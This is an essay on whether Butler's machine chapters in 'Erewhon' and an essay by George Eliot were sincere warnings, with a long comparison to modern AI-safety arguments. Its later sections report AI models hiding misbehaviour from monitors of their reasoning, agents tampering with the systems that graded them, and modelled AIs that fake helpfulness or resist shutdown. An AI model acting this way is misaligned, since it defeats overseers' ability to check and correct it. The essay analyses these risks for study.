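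Samuel Butler told Darwin that he was aiming at "Butler's analogy", meaning *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Bishop Joseph Butler. The *Analogy* compares God's government as the Bible describes it with the principles people can observe in nature, as part of an argument that God created both. This may have been awkward to tell Darwin, who had quoted the book at the front of the *Origin*'s second edition.

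Butler also told Darwin why he had hidden the target. He thought the novel already contained as much religious heresy as it could bear. An explanation would also have made the argument less plausible, and he was counting on its plausibility to win readers. Finally, he thought a puzzle was more amusing. He compared his method to advertisers painting "Who is Griffiths?" on walls to make people curious about a maker of safes.

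Butler visited the Darwins on 19 May, and in *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872* he promised to send the second edition, whose preface would show him as "having intended no villainy by the machines". In that preface, Butler says that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He is surprised that no reviewer has thought of the book at which "the specious misuse of analogy would seem most naturally levelled". He refuses to name the book there, though he told Darwin which one he meant.

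### Was it a joke about Darwin?

Whether or not Butler had mocked Darwin, he had good reason to deny it, because he admired Darwin and had already exchanged friendly letters with him. Jones (1912) prints one of these letters, in which Darwin praises Butler's "rare powers of writing".

Butler's later quarrel with Darwin makes the denial look more suspicious than it is. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, distinguishes Butler's dispute with Darwinism from his dispute with Darwin himself. Butler came to believe that Darwin left too much to luck, because natural selection could work only on whatever variations happened to arise. Like the French naturalist Lamarck, he thought that creatures' needs and efforts directed variation, and that their offspring inherited the results. He objected to Darwin personally because the *Origin* had slighted earlier evolutionists,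 including Darwin's grandfather Erasmus.

Both disputes began after Butler had written about the machines. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, dates the break with Darwin to at least ten years after the first machine essays. Kerrigan (2011) writes in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development* that Butler did not fully understand what was distinctive about Darwin's theory until he was finishing *Life and Habit*, five years after *Erewhon*.

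The best evidence for Butler's denial that he had ridiculed natural selection is what he wrote after turning against Darwin. By 1880 he was attacking Darwin in print, and it would have suited him to claim that he had seen through the theory as a young man and mocked it. Instead, he admits in *Unconscious Memory* (1880) that he had been one of Darwin's "many enthusiastic admirers" and had failed to notice what was wrong with the theory, an embarrassing admission that he had no reason to invent.

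The machine chapters would also make a poor attack on Darwin. To discredit a theory by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, a writer has to keep to the theory's premises. Butler's professor replaces natural selection with selection by the people who buy machines, so an absurd result might only show that the replacement was a mistake. Atmore does think one of Butler's targets was Darwin's habit of moving too easily between natural selection and selection by breeders, but he considers the novel less critical of Darwin than people commonly suppose.

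### Was it a sincere warning?

Butler returned to the danger from machines in 1865 and again in 1872, nine years after he first wrote about it, but this persistence may not show that he was serious. He recalled in his 1901 preface that he wrote hardly anything between 1865 and 1870 because he was trying to become a painter. In the autumn of 1870 a friend suggested that he string his old articles together into a book, and he worked on it on Sundays. He seems to have been reusing his best material rather than acting on a constant worry about machines.

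The 1863 letter is also openly comic in places. Butler regrets that "flirtation, courtship and matrimony" between machines still seem very remote, and ends by presenting the whole subject "gratis to the members of the Philosophical Society". The American critic Lewis Mumford thought readers should discount only the letter's call to destroy every machine. That call is hard to take literally from someone who, as Kerrigan mentions, later experimented with photography. But Butler could still have meant the argument seriously, and he could have believed in the danger without believing in the remedy.

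Butler's 1880 account is stronger evidence that he didn't mean the warning sincerely. He says there was "plenty of amusement" in the idea of living machines, but that he believed more in his other theory, that machines are limbs. He still thought this the best way of looking at machines when he wrote *Erewhon* in 1870 and 1871. The space he gave each theory in the book is a poor guide to what he believed. The professor's argument gets most of three chapters and the limb theory a couple of pages, partly because Butler had lost his copy of the limb article and partly because "there was more amusement in the other view".

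Butler's memory was imperfect. He says he published the limb article a few days or weeks after the first letter, but the gap was more than two years. He also admits that he cannot remember exactly what his position was in 1863, and he had destroyed much of what he wrote on the subject.

Butler did take one part of the professor's case seriously. He described a cat that pounces on a clockwork mouse because it looks and moves like a real one. He then imagined a better toy that could stop, start again and appear to eat, and finally a machine with a suitable action for every emergency of life. He thought people would have to call such a machine alive, and that perhaps being alive is nothing more than being a very complicated machine. If so, machines might come to life by becoming complicated enough, and he wrote that we were "certainly doing our best to make them so".

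By 1880 Butler had gone further and decided that every molecule is alive and conscious to some degree. On that view the professor was right that a steam engine may be slightly conscious, but so is a paving stone, and such slight consciousness gives no reason to expect machines to rule people. Butler was therefore sincerely interested in whether life is mechanical, but this did not commit him to predicting that machines would take over.

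Allen calls Butler "a satirist captured by a serious thought". In *Life and Habit*, Butler admitted that he had not seriously believed his theory of inheritance when he began writing about it, but by the end he insisted that he was in "very serious earnest". The zoologist Marcus Hartog reported that biologists took the book as a gigantic joke. Butler's playful treatment of an idea at first does not rule out that he later believed it, but in the case of machines he moved towards a different theory.

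### Was it a lesson in false analogy?

The explanation Butler gave Darwin fits many of the professor's arguments. The professor says, for example, that a hen's eggshell is as much a machine as an egg-cup, because both are devices for holding something. They do share that function, but this is no evidence that egg-cups could ever come to life. The professor repeatedly finds a real resemblance between machines and living things and then expects it to extend much further.

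Paley's argument from design, which used the example of a watch, also depends on comparing living things with machines. Hans-Peter Breuer connected it with Butler's machine chapters in a 1975 article in *Modern Philology*. Atmore sets out the logic. Paley argued that animal bodies are complex like machines, so they probably have a designer too. The professor reverses the comparison, arguing that machines feed and breed like animals, so they may also become conscious. A reader who finds the professor's argument absurd therefore has some reason to doubt Paley's. On this interpretation, Butler was mocking a whole style of religious argument, including the bishop's *Analogy*.

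Butler's next book shows that he was willing and able to argue for something he did not believe. He wrote *The Fair Haven* (1873) as if it were a defence of Christ's miracles by a pious man who had recently died. Kerrigan reports that the *Rock*, a conservative church paper, discussed its merits in two issues, and that a clergyman recommended it to a friend he hoped to convert. Yet Butler had filled the book with arguments against the Resurrection, many from his own anonymous pamphlet. Darwin told Butler that he would not have suspected the author of being unorthodox if he had not already known.

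There are still reasons to doubt that Butler planned the machine chapters as an attack on the *Analogy*. He gave this explanation only after reviewers had criticised him, and he did not mention it in his 1880 account of how he developed the machine theory. In the 1901 preface he wrote, "There is no central idea underlying *Erewhon*". He may have begun with an amusing idea and noticed afterwards that it made a good parody of the bishop.

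The explanation also leaves out the professor's best arguments, which do not depend on analogy. His points about dependence on steam and about competition between manufacturers would hold even if machines were nothing like animals.

### How scholars take the professor

Taylor and Dorin assume in *Babbage Meets Darwin* that the speeches in *Erewhon* represent Butler's own thinking, because he developed them from his earlier essays. But those essays contradict each other, as do the two Erewhonian writers he based on them, so he could not have fully agreed with both. Taylor and Dorin also quote the novelist E. M. Forster, who admired Butler for "muddling up the actual and the impossible" until readers could not tell them apart.

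Other scholars have been more interested in using Butler's ideas. Bruce Mazlish discusses him in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), a history of how people and machines have evolved together, and George Dyson borrowed the title of the 1863 letter for a 1997 book that extends its premise to computer networks. Neither use depends on whether Butler was worried about machines. Kerrigan reports that the original manuscript of *Erewhon* describes the book as "satire and imagination", but he considers the label "satirist" inadequate for Butler, who often let conflicting interpretations stand side by side.

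Butler was playing with an argument whose premises interested him more than its conclusion. He was very probably not mocking Darwin, and he probably did not expect machines to replace humanity.

### Which of Eliot's speakers is Eliot?

George Eliot's essay presents a similar problem, because she gives the fear of machines to Theophrastus and the reassurance to Trost. *Babbage Meets Darwin* treats the fear as largely Eliot's own, and finds in the essay a concern that scientists are ignoring the long-term consequences of their inventions. The critic James Buzard suggests instead that Theophrastus, "and perhaps Eliot too", may be wishing for the end of a self-important humanity.

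Small rejects Buzard's suggestion because it overlooks the comedy and the dialogue form. She calls the essay a "parodic exercise" aimed at how Eliot's contemporaries speculated about the future. Theophrastus and Trost both exaggerate wildly. Theophrastus says he has vented a "raving notion", and Trost thinks that London's former scavengers will enjoy studying the vortices involved in producing epic poems. Neither persuades the other, and on Small's reading neither has any authority.

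The arrangement of the book supports her. Theophrastus disappears in the next essay, the last in the volume, and Eliot seems to argue in her own voice against the idea that humanity is heading for a single universal culture. She could evidently write without him when she wanted to. Lewes's rejection of Theophrastus's theory of consciousness supports the same reading.

Small's evidence shows that Eliot did not endorse Theophrastus's reasoning, but not whether the silent planet at the end of the essay troubled her, since people can make fun of how others argue about a danger and still fear it. Small cites no statement by Eliot about what she meant.

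### Belief, soundness and prediction

Whether Butler believed his argument does not settle whether it is sound. He told Darwin in a letter that the theory was "obviously absurd", but in the same letter he said he was incapable of forming a scientific opinion worth a moment's consideration. His statement therefore carries little weight against the theory, and a critic still has to find the step that fails.

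Atmore goes through the professor's arguments one at a time and says it is not very important how seriously Butler meant them. He finds, for example, that the professor first credits machines with free will, because a neglected engine may refuse to work, and later denies that even people have it. These claims conflict whether Butler was joking, and may have planted the contradiction, or was serious and made a mistake.

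What an author believed matters more when people credit him with a prediction:

| Claim | Does it depend on what Butler believed? |
|---|---|
| He published the idea that machines might supplant people in 1863 | No |
| The professor's argument about competition is sound | No |
| Later events resemble what the professor described | No |
| Butler expected machines to rule people | Yes |
| Butler was trying to warn his readers | Yes |
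| Butler's foresight is a reason to trust his other forecasts | Yes |

Butler published his two opposing theories of machines within a month of each other, so he does not deserve credit for foresight merely if one of them proves right. Anyone who praises his foresight has to say which theory he favored. By his own later account, it was the theory that machines are extra limbs for humans.

Small thinks Eliot's essay anticipated how people now argue about automation, including their habit of assuming that a machine with one limited ability will soon have unlimited ones. Eliot can deserve credit for foresight even if she believed neither speaker, because she only had to notice this habit to parody it.

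New documents could settle some of this. A private letter from 1863 in which Butler told a friend that machines frightened him would be strong evidence of a sincere warning, because he then had no reviewers to placate and no apology to make to Darwin. If his drafts of the machine chapters included notes on Bishop Butler's *Analogy* dated before the first reviews in April 1872, they would show that he did not invent his explanation afterwards. For Eliot, the most useful find would be a letter in which she told Lewes or her publisher what she wanted readers to make of Theophrastus.

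## How the Victorian arguments compare with those of AI safety

Whether or not Butler and Eliot meant what they wrote, AI-safety researchers now make several of the same arguments in earnest. The arguments are most similar on how competition selects machines, how people gradually come to depend on them, and why someone might want to give up a technology. The Victorians wrote much less about how a machine that does what its makers asked could still be dangerous.

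### Selection: Butler and Hendrycks

Butler argued in 1863 that people were breeding ever more capable machines. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a similar argument about AI, using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differential survival. AI systems meet all three, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

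Hendrycks adds that none of this requires reproduction. Google's Chrome, for example, was so popular that rival browsers imitated it, and Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology. Butler had likewise accounted for machines' lack of offspring by saying that people copy the designs they like.

Butler's professor never properly explained why machines that people choose for their usefulness would end up ruling them, but Hendrycks has an explanation. If a firm has to drop one of two AI systems, and one is easy to switch off while the other is so bound up with daily operations that removing it would be expensive, it will drop the first. When thousands of firms do the same, most of the surviving systems will be hard to remove, although nobody wanted that. A system that only appears useful may also sell as well as one that is useful.

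Hendrycks calls AI systems "selfish" if they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend anything. His explanation strengthens Butler's argument, but only for traits that buyers cannot see or would lose too much by refusing. Buyers can still reject a machine that is obviously hard to stop, as the mill owners could.

The professor's critics had replied that people do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich develop the same reply in *The Selfish Machine?* by comparing AI with dogs. Breeders made dogs meek by killing those that attacked people, or at least not breeding from them. This selective breeding meets Lewontin's conditions but produces the opposite of selfishness. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build and release. Boudry and Friederich do not conclude that AI must be safe, since some breeders wanted fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems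 would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and copied themselves without human supervision.

A clever system might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would want to do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. This is a good answer to the fear of deliberate deceit, but systems can also spread because their judges make mistakes, even if no system wants anything.

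Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proves a result of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give AI systems computing power according to a score that adds a system's real ability to its success at fooling the judges. An honest system scores 8, all for ability. Its rival scores 7 for ability and 3 for deception, totalling 10. The rival therefore multiplies 1.25 times as fast, and if the two start out equally common, it is about nine times as common after ten generations. Harris suggests judging AI systems by how well they do a precisely defined task instead of by human opinion. This would help where such a task exists, but much of what people want from machines is hard to define that way.

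Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines which ones do. Butler's machines belong in the first group and Alfred Marshall's, which find their own fuel and copy themselves, in the second. Boudry thinks the paper overstates how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and "absolute and complete". Butler had assumed in 1863 that the birth of new machines would "remain always in our hands".

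### Dependence: *Erewhon*, Marx and gradual disempowerment

Butler's professor worried about people's dependence on machines, while *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that economies, governments and cultures will stop needing people.

They argue that these institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because the institutions cannot run without human work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Businesses produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per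 cent.

If AI did most of the work, this second reason would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. They also expect one institution's failure to spread to others. For instance, if the state supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. In a simple model they present, wages first grow and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so rising pay would not prove that all was well.

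*Erewhon* already contains the argument about competition. The professor said that anyone who neglected machines would fall behind and perhaps die, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries that insist on human oversight to lose to those that do not. Neither argument depends on the machines being hostile. But the professor's machines still relied on many stokers and coal merchants, who could in principle have stopped work together.

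Marx comes closer to the modern argument, because he saw that employers bought machinery partly to need their workers less. When James Nasmyth introduced self-acting tools after the strikes of 1851 and halved his workforce, the men he dismissed lost their power to bargain with him. But other employers still needed labour, so workers as a class could still strike. Kulveit and colleagues describe what would happen if every employer, and the army too, could replace people with machines as Nasmyth did. Marx's remedy, in which the working class takes power, would then be much harder to carry out, because workers who had been replaced could not threaten to strike.

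*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The professor's case also depended on continued progress, and he wanted to stop machines while they were still weak. If AI stopped improving while institutions still needed human workers, those workers would keep much of their leverage.

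### Self-improvement: the 1847 joke and I. J. Good

The *Primitive Expounder* joked in 1847 that calculating machines might "remedy all their own defects" and go on to have ideas beyond human reach. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued seriously for a similar outcome in 1959. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes him as writing that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Good thought that whether this led to utopia or to extermination would depend on the machines, so it was important to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

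Good's better-known version is in his 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people could, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would soon leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

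The joke and Good's article describe a similar outcome, but only Good explains how a machine could reach it. A calculator that fixed all its own defects would just be a perfect calculator, whereas Good's machine can improve on its own design, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next one.

Good's conclusion still depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one before. Suppose the first redesign adds 1 unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never reaches 2 units. If each redesign instead adds one and a half times as much as the last, the first ten add about 113 units in total. Good assumed something like the second case without showing why improvements would not get harder to find.

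Self-design also does not guarantee progress in Harris's model, where each AI designs its successors and people decide which of them to run. A line of AIs could keep designing worse and worse descendants. To prove that the AIs' success approaches the highest level they could reach, Harris has to assume that success has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of copies like itself.

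### Successors that feel nothing: Eliot and Bostrom

In 1970 Good described a future very like the silent planet in George Eliot's essay. If machines took over and people died out, he wrote, the machines' society might continue "in a complex and interesting manner", but it would be pointless if they were not conscious. He called this a "zombie world" and valued it at zero. He thought it better than many human societies, in which a few people had lived in luxury while most were miserable, because he valued those at less than zero. Eliot's Theophrastus had likewise counted the absence of pain in the planet's favour.

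The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of AI more capable than people, describes in more detail how this could happen. Bostrom imagines digital minds that compete for work and can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. If a program without feelings does a job more cheaply, a mind that uses it will outcompete one that does not. After enough of these substitutions, the economy might be enormously productive with nobody left to enjoy it, which Bostrom compares to "a Disneyland without children".

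The closest match between a Victorian text and a modern one is probably between Eliot and Bostrom. Both think competition could favour unconscious machines, and both regard the loss of consciousness as a separate disaster from the loss of human control. Bostrom reasons more carefully, because he leaves open whether the most efficient minds would be unconscious, while Eliot's narrator, Theophrastus, takes it for granted.

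### Relinquishment: Erewhon's ban and the campaign against superintelligence

*AI Risk & Opportunity* starts its timeline with Butler's 1863 letter, which it says recommended that people give up machine technology. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence that calls for something much narrower, a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported building it.

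The signatories' position is closer to that of Butler's professor than to that of his letter, since the professor also feared what machines were becoming more than any machine that existed. But he wanted to destroy 300 years of improvements, while the signatories ask nobody to give up a machine already in use, so they avoid most of the difficulty he faced with a population that had come to depend on steam. They also state the conditions for ending the ban, whereas the Erewhonians forbade invention permanently.

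Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing advocates of AI-safety research, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want an international treaty that would have inspectors monitor all large collections of advanced computer chips, and they want to ban publishing research on more powerful AI methods. They accept that governments might have to use force against a country that refused to comply.

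The Erewhonians had a similar plan and burned both the engineers' workshops and the treatises on mechanics. Anyone who wants to stop a technology from spreading has to deal with both the equipment and the knowledge. But Erewhon was isolated and needed to control only its own inventors. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, no matter where somebody builds it, so a ban in one country would not protect even that country.

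Lawmakers today would also have trouble deciding what to ban. The Erewhonians decided by a machine's age, so their ban included a laundry mangle. Computing power is a better guide to what an AI can do, but a limit on it would catch some harmless projects and miss dangerous ones that achieved more with fewer chips. This is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to restrict research.

### Machines as tools: modern sceptics

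The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so they allow for large effects. But they expect the economy to take decades to absorb AI, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI systems. They also think businesses will have little use for badly controlled AI, because it would make too many mistakes.

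The second Erewhonian also thought machines were tools, and Eliot's Trost expected each new machine to need more skilled people. Narayanan and Kapoor have better arguments than either. The Erewhonian called machines limbs and assumed that limbs obey, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor propose ways to make AI obey, such as auditing it, limiting its access to other systems and building in devices to cut it off when something goes wrong. Their case depends on whether people would use these safeguards when a rival could move faster without them, so they have to answer the professor's point about competition.

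Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a different reason for confidence. He argues that living things have goals because they must constantly maintain themselves or die. A thirsty animal looks for water because natural selection has eliminated animals that did not, whereas a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Chatbots do not need to maintain themselves and take their goals from their users, so he concludes that they have no motive to dominate anyone. Peirce made a similar point in 1887 when he wrote that a machine cannot find its own problems or feed itself.

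Heylighen's argument works against the novelists, whose locomotives resent their masters without good reason, but less well against the worry that a machine could be dangerous while pursuing a goal a person gave it.

### Goals that leave something out

AI researchers have found it surprisingly hard to tell a machine what they want. Heylighen illustrates the difficulty with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat. Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

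Less powerful systems already do this. Hendrycks describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game in which boats scored points for hitting targets along the course. The designers meant the points to encourage fast racing. Instead, the AI kept circling the same three targets, crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished. It still outscored players who followed the course.

Ada Lovelace's warning about wrong orders and Melville's story of a mechanical bell-ringer that kills its maker had already shown that an obedient machine can be dangerous. But the bell-ringer's maker could have saved himself by standing somewhere else, whereas the designers of the boat that scored points without racing would have had to predict every way it could do so. No Victorian writer seems to have noticed that this problem can get worse as machines improve, because a more capable machine finds more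 of these ways.

### The potato, the coal-digger and instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008. As Boudry and Friederich quote him, he expected AIs to have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly built them otherwise. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." An AI that proves theorems has a very different goal, but it too will fail if somebody switches it off. Bostrom's 2014 version also covers other means, including resources, better technology and greater intelligence.

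Butler never found a process that would set machines against people. Instrumental convergence would have given him one, and it requires no natural selection, resentment or consciousness. A machine with a harmless goal could resist its owner simply because the owner was about to stop it from reaching that goal.

Two Victorian examples come close to describing instrumental convergence. To qualify, an example has to show an agent seeking something because it helps with a further goal, and give a reason to expect agents with quite different goals to seek the same thing.

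Butler's potato sends its shoots across a dark cellar to the window, but it does not work out that light would be useful for some other purpose. Natural selection gave potatoes their habit of growing towards light. If the potato's further goal is to survive, other plants seek light for the same goal, so the example is not evidence about agents whose goals differ.

Marshall's machine comes much closer. It can reason about future events, so it could dig for coal because it had worked out that it would need fuel later. Coal would also help it do almost anything else. But Marshall explains the search for fuel mainly by natural selection. Although he has the other parts of the argument, he never makes the general claim that machines with different purposes, such as geometry and weaving, would all seek coal without being built to look for it.

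That claim remains in dispute. Quillette says it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. Heylighen argues that no real machine could calculate the consequences of its actions for a goal in the open world, because the possibilities multiply too quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan how to convert the universe into paperclips, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would avoid being switched off. People cannot calculate all the consequences of their actions either, yet they know they must stay alive to finish a job.

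### Training, deception and research on safety

Victorian engineers knew what each part of a machine was for because they had put it there. Developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of data, and the systems acquire abilities that nobody designed. Hendrycks contrasts Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer whose rules people could inspect, with later programs that learned by playing against themselves. Marshall's learning machine anticipated systems that learn better than anything else in the period did. But Marshall thought of learning as an ability, and he did not worry that the machine's owner might not know what it had learned.

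A machine that people train and then test could learn to pass the test without learning to behave well. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The paper also describes a 2026 OpenAI test in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

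Punishing selfish AI systems more harshly may not help. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people restrict the copying of systems they judge to be selfish, and their judgement is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to be helpful reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. If this penalty removes less than about 12 per cent of a system's copies, selfish systems grow fastest. Between 12 and 56 per cent, helpful systems grow fastest. Above 56 per cent, systems that pretend to be helpful grow fastest, because helpful systems are sometimes penalised by mistake and pretenders never are.

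Edward Page Mitchell's Baron Savitch hides the machine in his skull, but not to pass a test of his behavior. Butler's professor warned against trusting "the moral sense of any machine" without considering that a machine might fake one. In *Ignis*, Archbold defeats the rebels by turning off the electricity. Good explained in 1970 why this might not work against a more intelligent machine, which could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should pay attention to what the machines wanted, and proposed an association to study the subject.

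The Victorians had no research on how to keep an intelligent machine safe. The nearest thing to it is Maxwell's 1868 paper on when a governor's corrections become unstable, which uses mathematics to determine whether a control will work. But Maxwell was studying how to keep an engine's speed steady, and nobody proposed a similar study of intelligent machines. Those who feared machines wanted to destroy them or change who owned them. Hendrycks, by contrast, discusses how to give AI better goals, inspect its internal workings and regulate the companies that build it, though he thinks each method has flaws.

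| Subject | Victorian version | Modern version | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Butler: people breed machines by copying useful ones | Hendrycks: competition spreads selfish AI | Closely, but Hendrycks explains how useful machines could turn against people |
| Slow dependence | *Erewhon* on competition, Marx on employers | Kulveit and colleagues: institutions stop needing people | Closely on competition, partly on the need for labour |
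| Self-improvement | The 1847 joke | Good's intelligence explosion | Same outcome, but no mechanism in 1847 |
| Unconscious successors | Eliot's silent planet | Good's "zombie world", Bostrom's Disneyland | Very closely |
| Relinquishment | Butler's letter, the Erewhonian ban | The 2025 Statement, Yudkowsky and Soares | Same idea, but the modern bans spare most machines |
| Machines as tools | The second Erewhonian, Trost | Narayanan and Kapoor | Similar conclusion, better reasons |
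| Machines without drives | Peirce | Heylighen | Closely |
| Incomplete goals | Lovelace's wrong orders, Melville's bell-ringer | Bostrom's paperclips, the racing boat | Partly |
| Instrumental convergence | Marshall's coal-digger | Omohundro, Bostrom | A near miss |
| Training instead of design | Marshall's learning machine | Self-taught game programs | Partly, without the worry |
| Deceiving overseers | Nothing close | Harris, Lo and Zhao | No match |
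| Research on safe machines | Maxwell on governors, at most | Good's proposed association and later work | No real match |

### Would machines treat us well?

Butler's 1863 letter differs most directly from the recent literature on how machines would treat people. Butler expected machines to be kind to us because they would need us to feed and repair them. Hendrycks thinks this kind of cooperation lasts only as long as both sides benefit from it. He says people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to offer us. Butler compared future people to well-kept horses and dogs, while Kulveit and colleagues compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

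Lo and Zhao, who quote Butler at the start of their paper, built a mathematical model to test his claim. In the model, an AI system can spend some of its resources on helping people or spend everything on copying itself. Helping is a disadvantage in normal times. But copies of the same system share software and equipment, so a single failure can hit all of them, and they may then need people to restore them. If people prefer to restore copies that have been helpful, helping serves as insurance against such failures.

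When restoration is the only reward people offer, natural selection favours helpful behaviour a fraction f of the time:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each generation, and c is the share of normal growth that helping costs. The accuracy with which people tell helpful systems from selfish ones is s, which runs from just above one half (little better than guessing) to 1. The last quantity, a, is the machines' capacity to restore themselves divided by people's capacity to restore them. If f comes out below 0 it counts as 0, and if it comes out above 1 it counts as 1. With a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, the formula gives these results:

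| Accuracy of human judgement (s) | Machines' capacity to restore themselves, relative to people's (a) | Helpful behaviour (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0% |

The top three rows represent the situation in Butler's letter, in which machines cannot restore themselves at all. Even in these rows, selection favours helpful behaviour at most half the time, and never if people judge badly. A machine that needs human help gains little by being helpful if selfish machines get nearly as much. Butler thought that machines' dependence on people was enough, but in this model people must also reward the machines that treat them well.

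The bottom row supports the recent writers. Helpful behaviour disappears once machines can do about half as much restoring as people can, long before they could do without human help. They could reach that point without better technology. If the number of AI systems doubles while people's total capacity to restore them stays the same, each system can expect half as much help, and *a* doubles.

People may also stop judging carefully. Telling helpful machines from selfish ones takes effort, but everyone benefits from helpful machines, including people who make no effort. Each person is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, just as each of the ten mill owners in the earlier example was tempted to buy an engine. Enforcing good behaviour for a while and then stopping does little good. If helping reduces growth by 5 per cent per generation and nobody rewards it, the ratio of helpful to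 selfish systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after fifty generations.

Lo and Zhao's model does support a weaker version of Butler's claim. Under its assumptions, machines that cannot restore themselves at all, and so depend completely on people, can never wipe people out. When the human population falls, these machines become less able to recover from failures, and their numbers fall too. They then do less harm, and the human population recovers.

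Lo and Zhao say that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities involved. Their model also leaves out what an AI system wants, so a machine in it helps people only when doing so benefits it. Butler's letter has the same limitation, although he also expected the machines to have excellent characters. When motor vehicles replaced horses, some owners kept a horse because they were fond of it. Similarly, a machine that cared about people might go on treating them well after it stopped needing them, but Butler gave no reason to expect that it would care.

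## How the predictions stand in 2026

Nobody can yet measure most of the quantities in Lo and Zhao's model, so Butler's hope that machines would treat people well is still hard to test. Other Victorian claims are easier to check.

Most of these writers gave no dates, so their predictions can never be proved wrong and deserve little credit just for coming true. Butler wrote in 1863 that only the date of the machines' victory was uncertain. Henry Adams allowed science several centuries, and the contented citizens in *Erewhon* expected to wait more than ten thousand years. The two writers who gave specific dates were wrong. Etzler promised a life without work by 1843, and W. Grove's novel had machines driving people out of the continental United States by 1950, though Grove may not have meant the date as a forecast. The others can still earn some credit for describing how machines would develop,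 if their descriptions were specific and few people agreed with them at the time.

The table judges only the claims, since Butler probably did not believe all of his.

| Claim | What would bear it out | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863: machines improve much faster than living things | Large gains in ability within a few years | Borne out |
| Butler, 1872: machines reproduce as a group, with human help | Machines do much of the work of making machines | Borne out |
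| Eliot, 1879: machines will supply, repair and reproduce themselves | Mines, power stations and factories that run without people | Open |
| Butler, 1872: machines get harder to give up | Withdrawing them does more and more harm | Borne out |
| Butler, 1863: machines will rule people | People can no longer stop or correct them | Open |
| Adams, 1862: people may be able to blow up the world | Weapons that threaten everyone | Largely borne out |
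| Eliot, 1879: the humbler kinds of work go first | Manual jobs disappear before mental ones | True of earlier machines, doubtful for AI |
| Eliot, 1879: people become fewer as machines take their work | Population falls for that reason | Contradicted so far |
| Lovelace, 1843: an engine might compose elaborate music | Machines compose it | Borne out |
| Lovelace, 1843: the engine cannot originate anything | No machine finds what nobody knew how to order | Contradicted in its popular form |
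| Butler, 1872: machines may become conscious | A test of consciousness that experts accept | Open |
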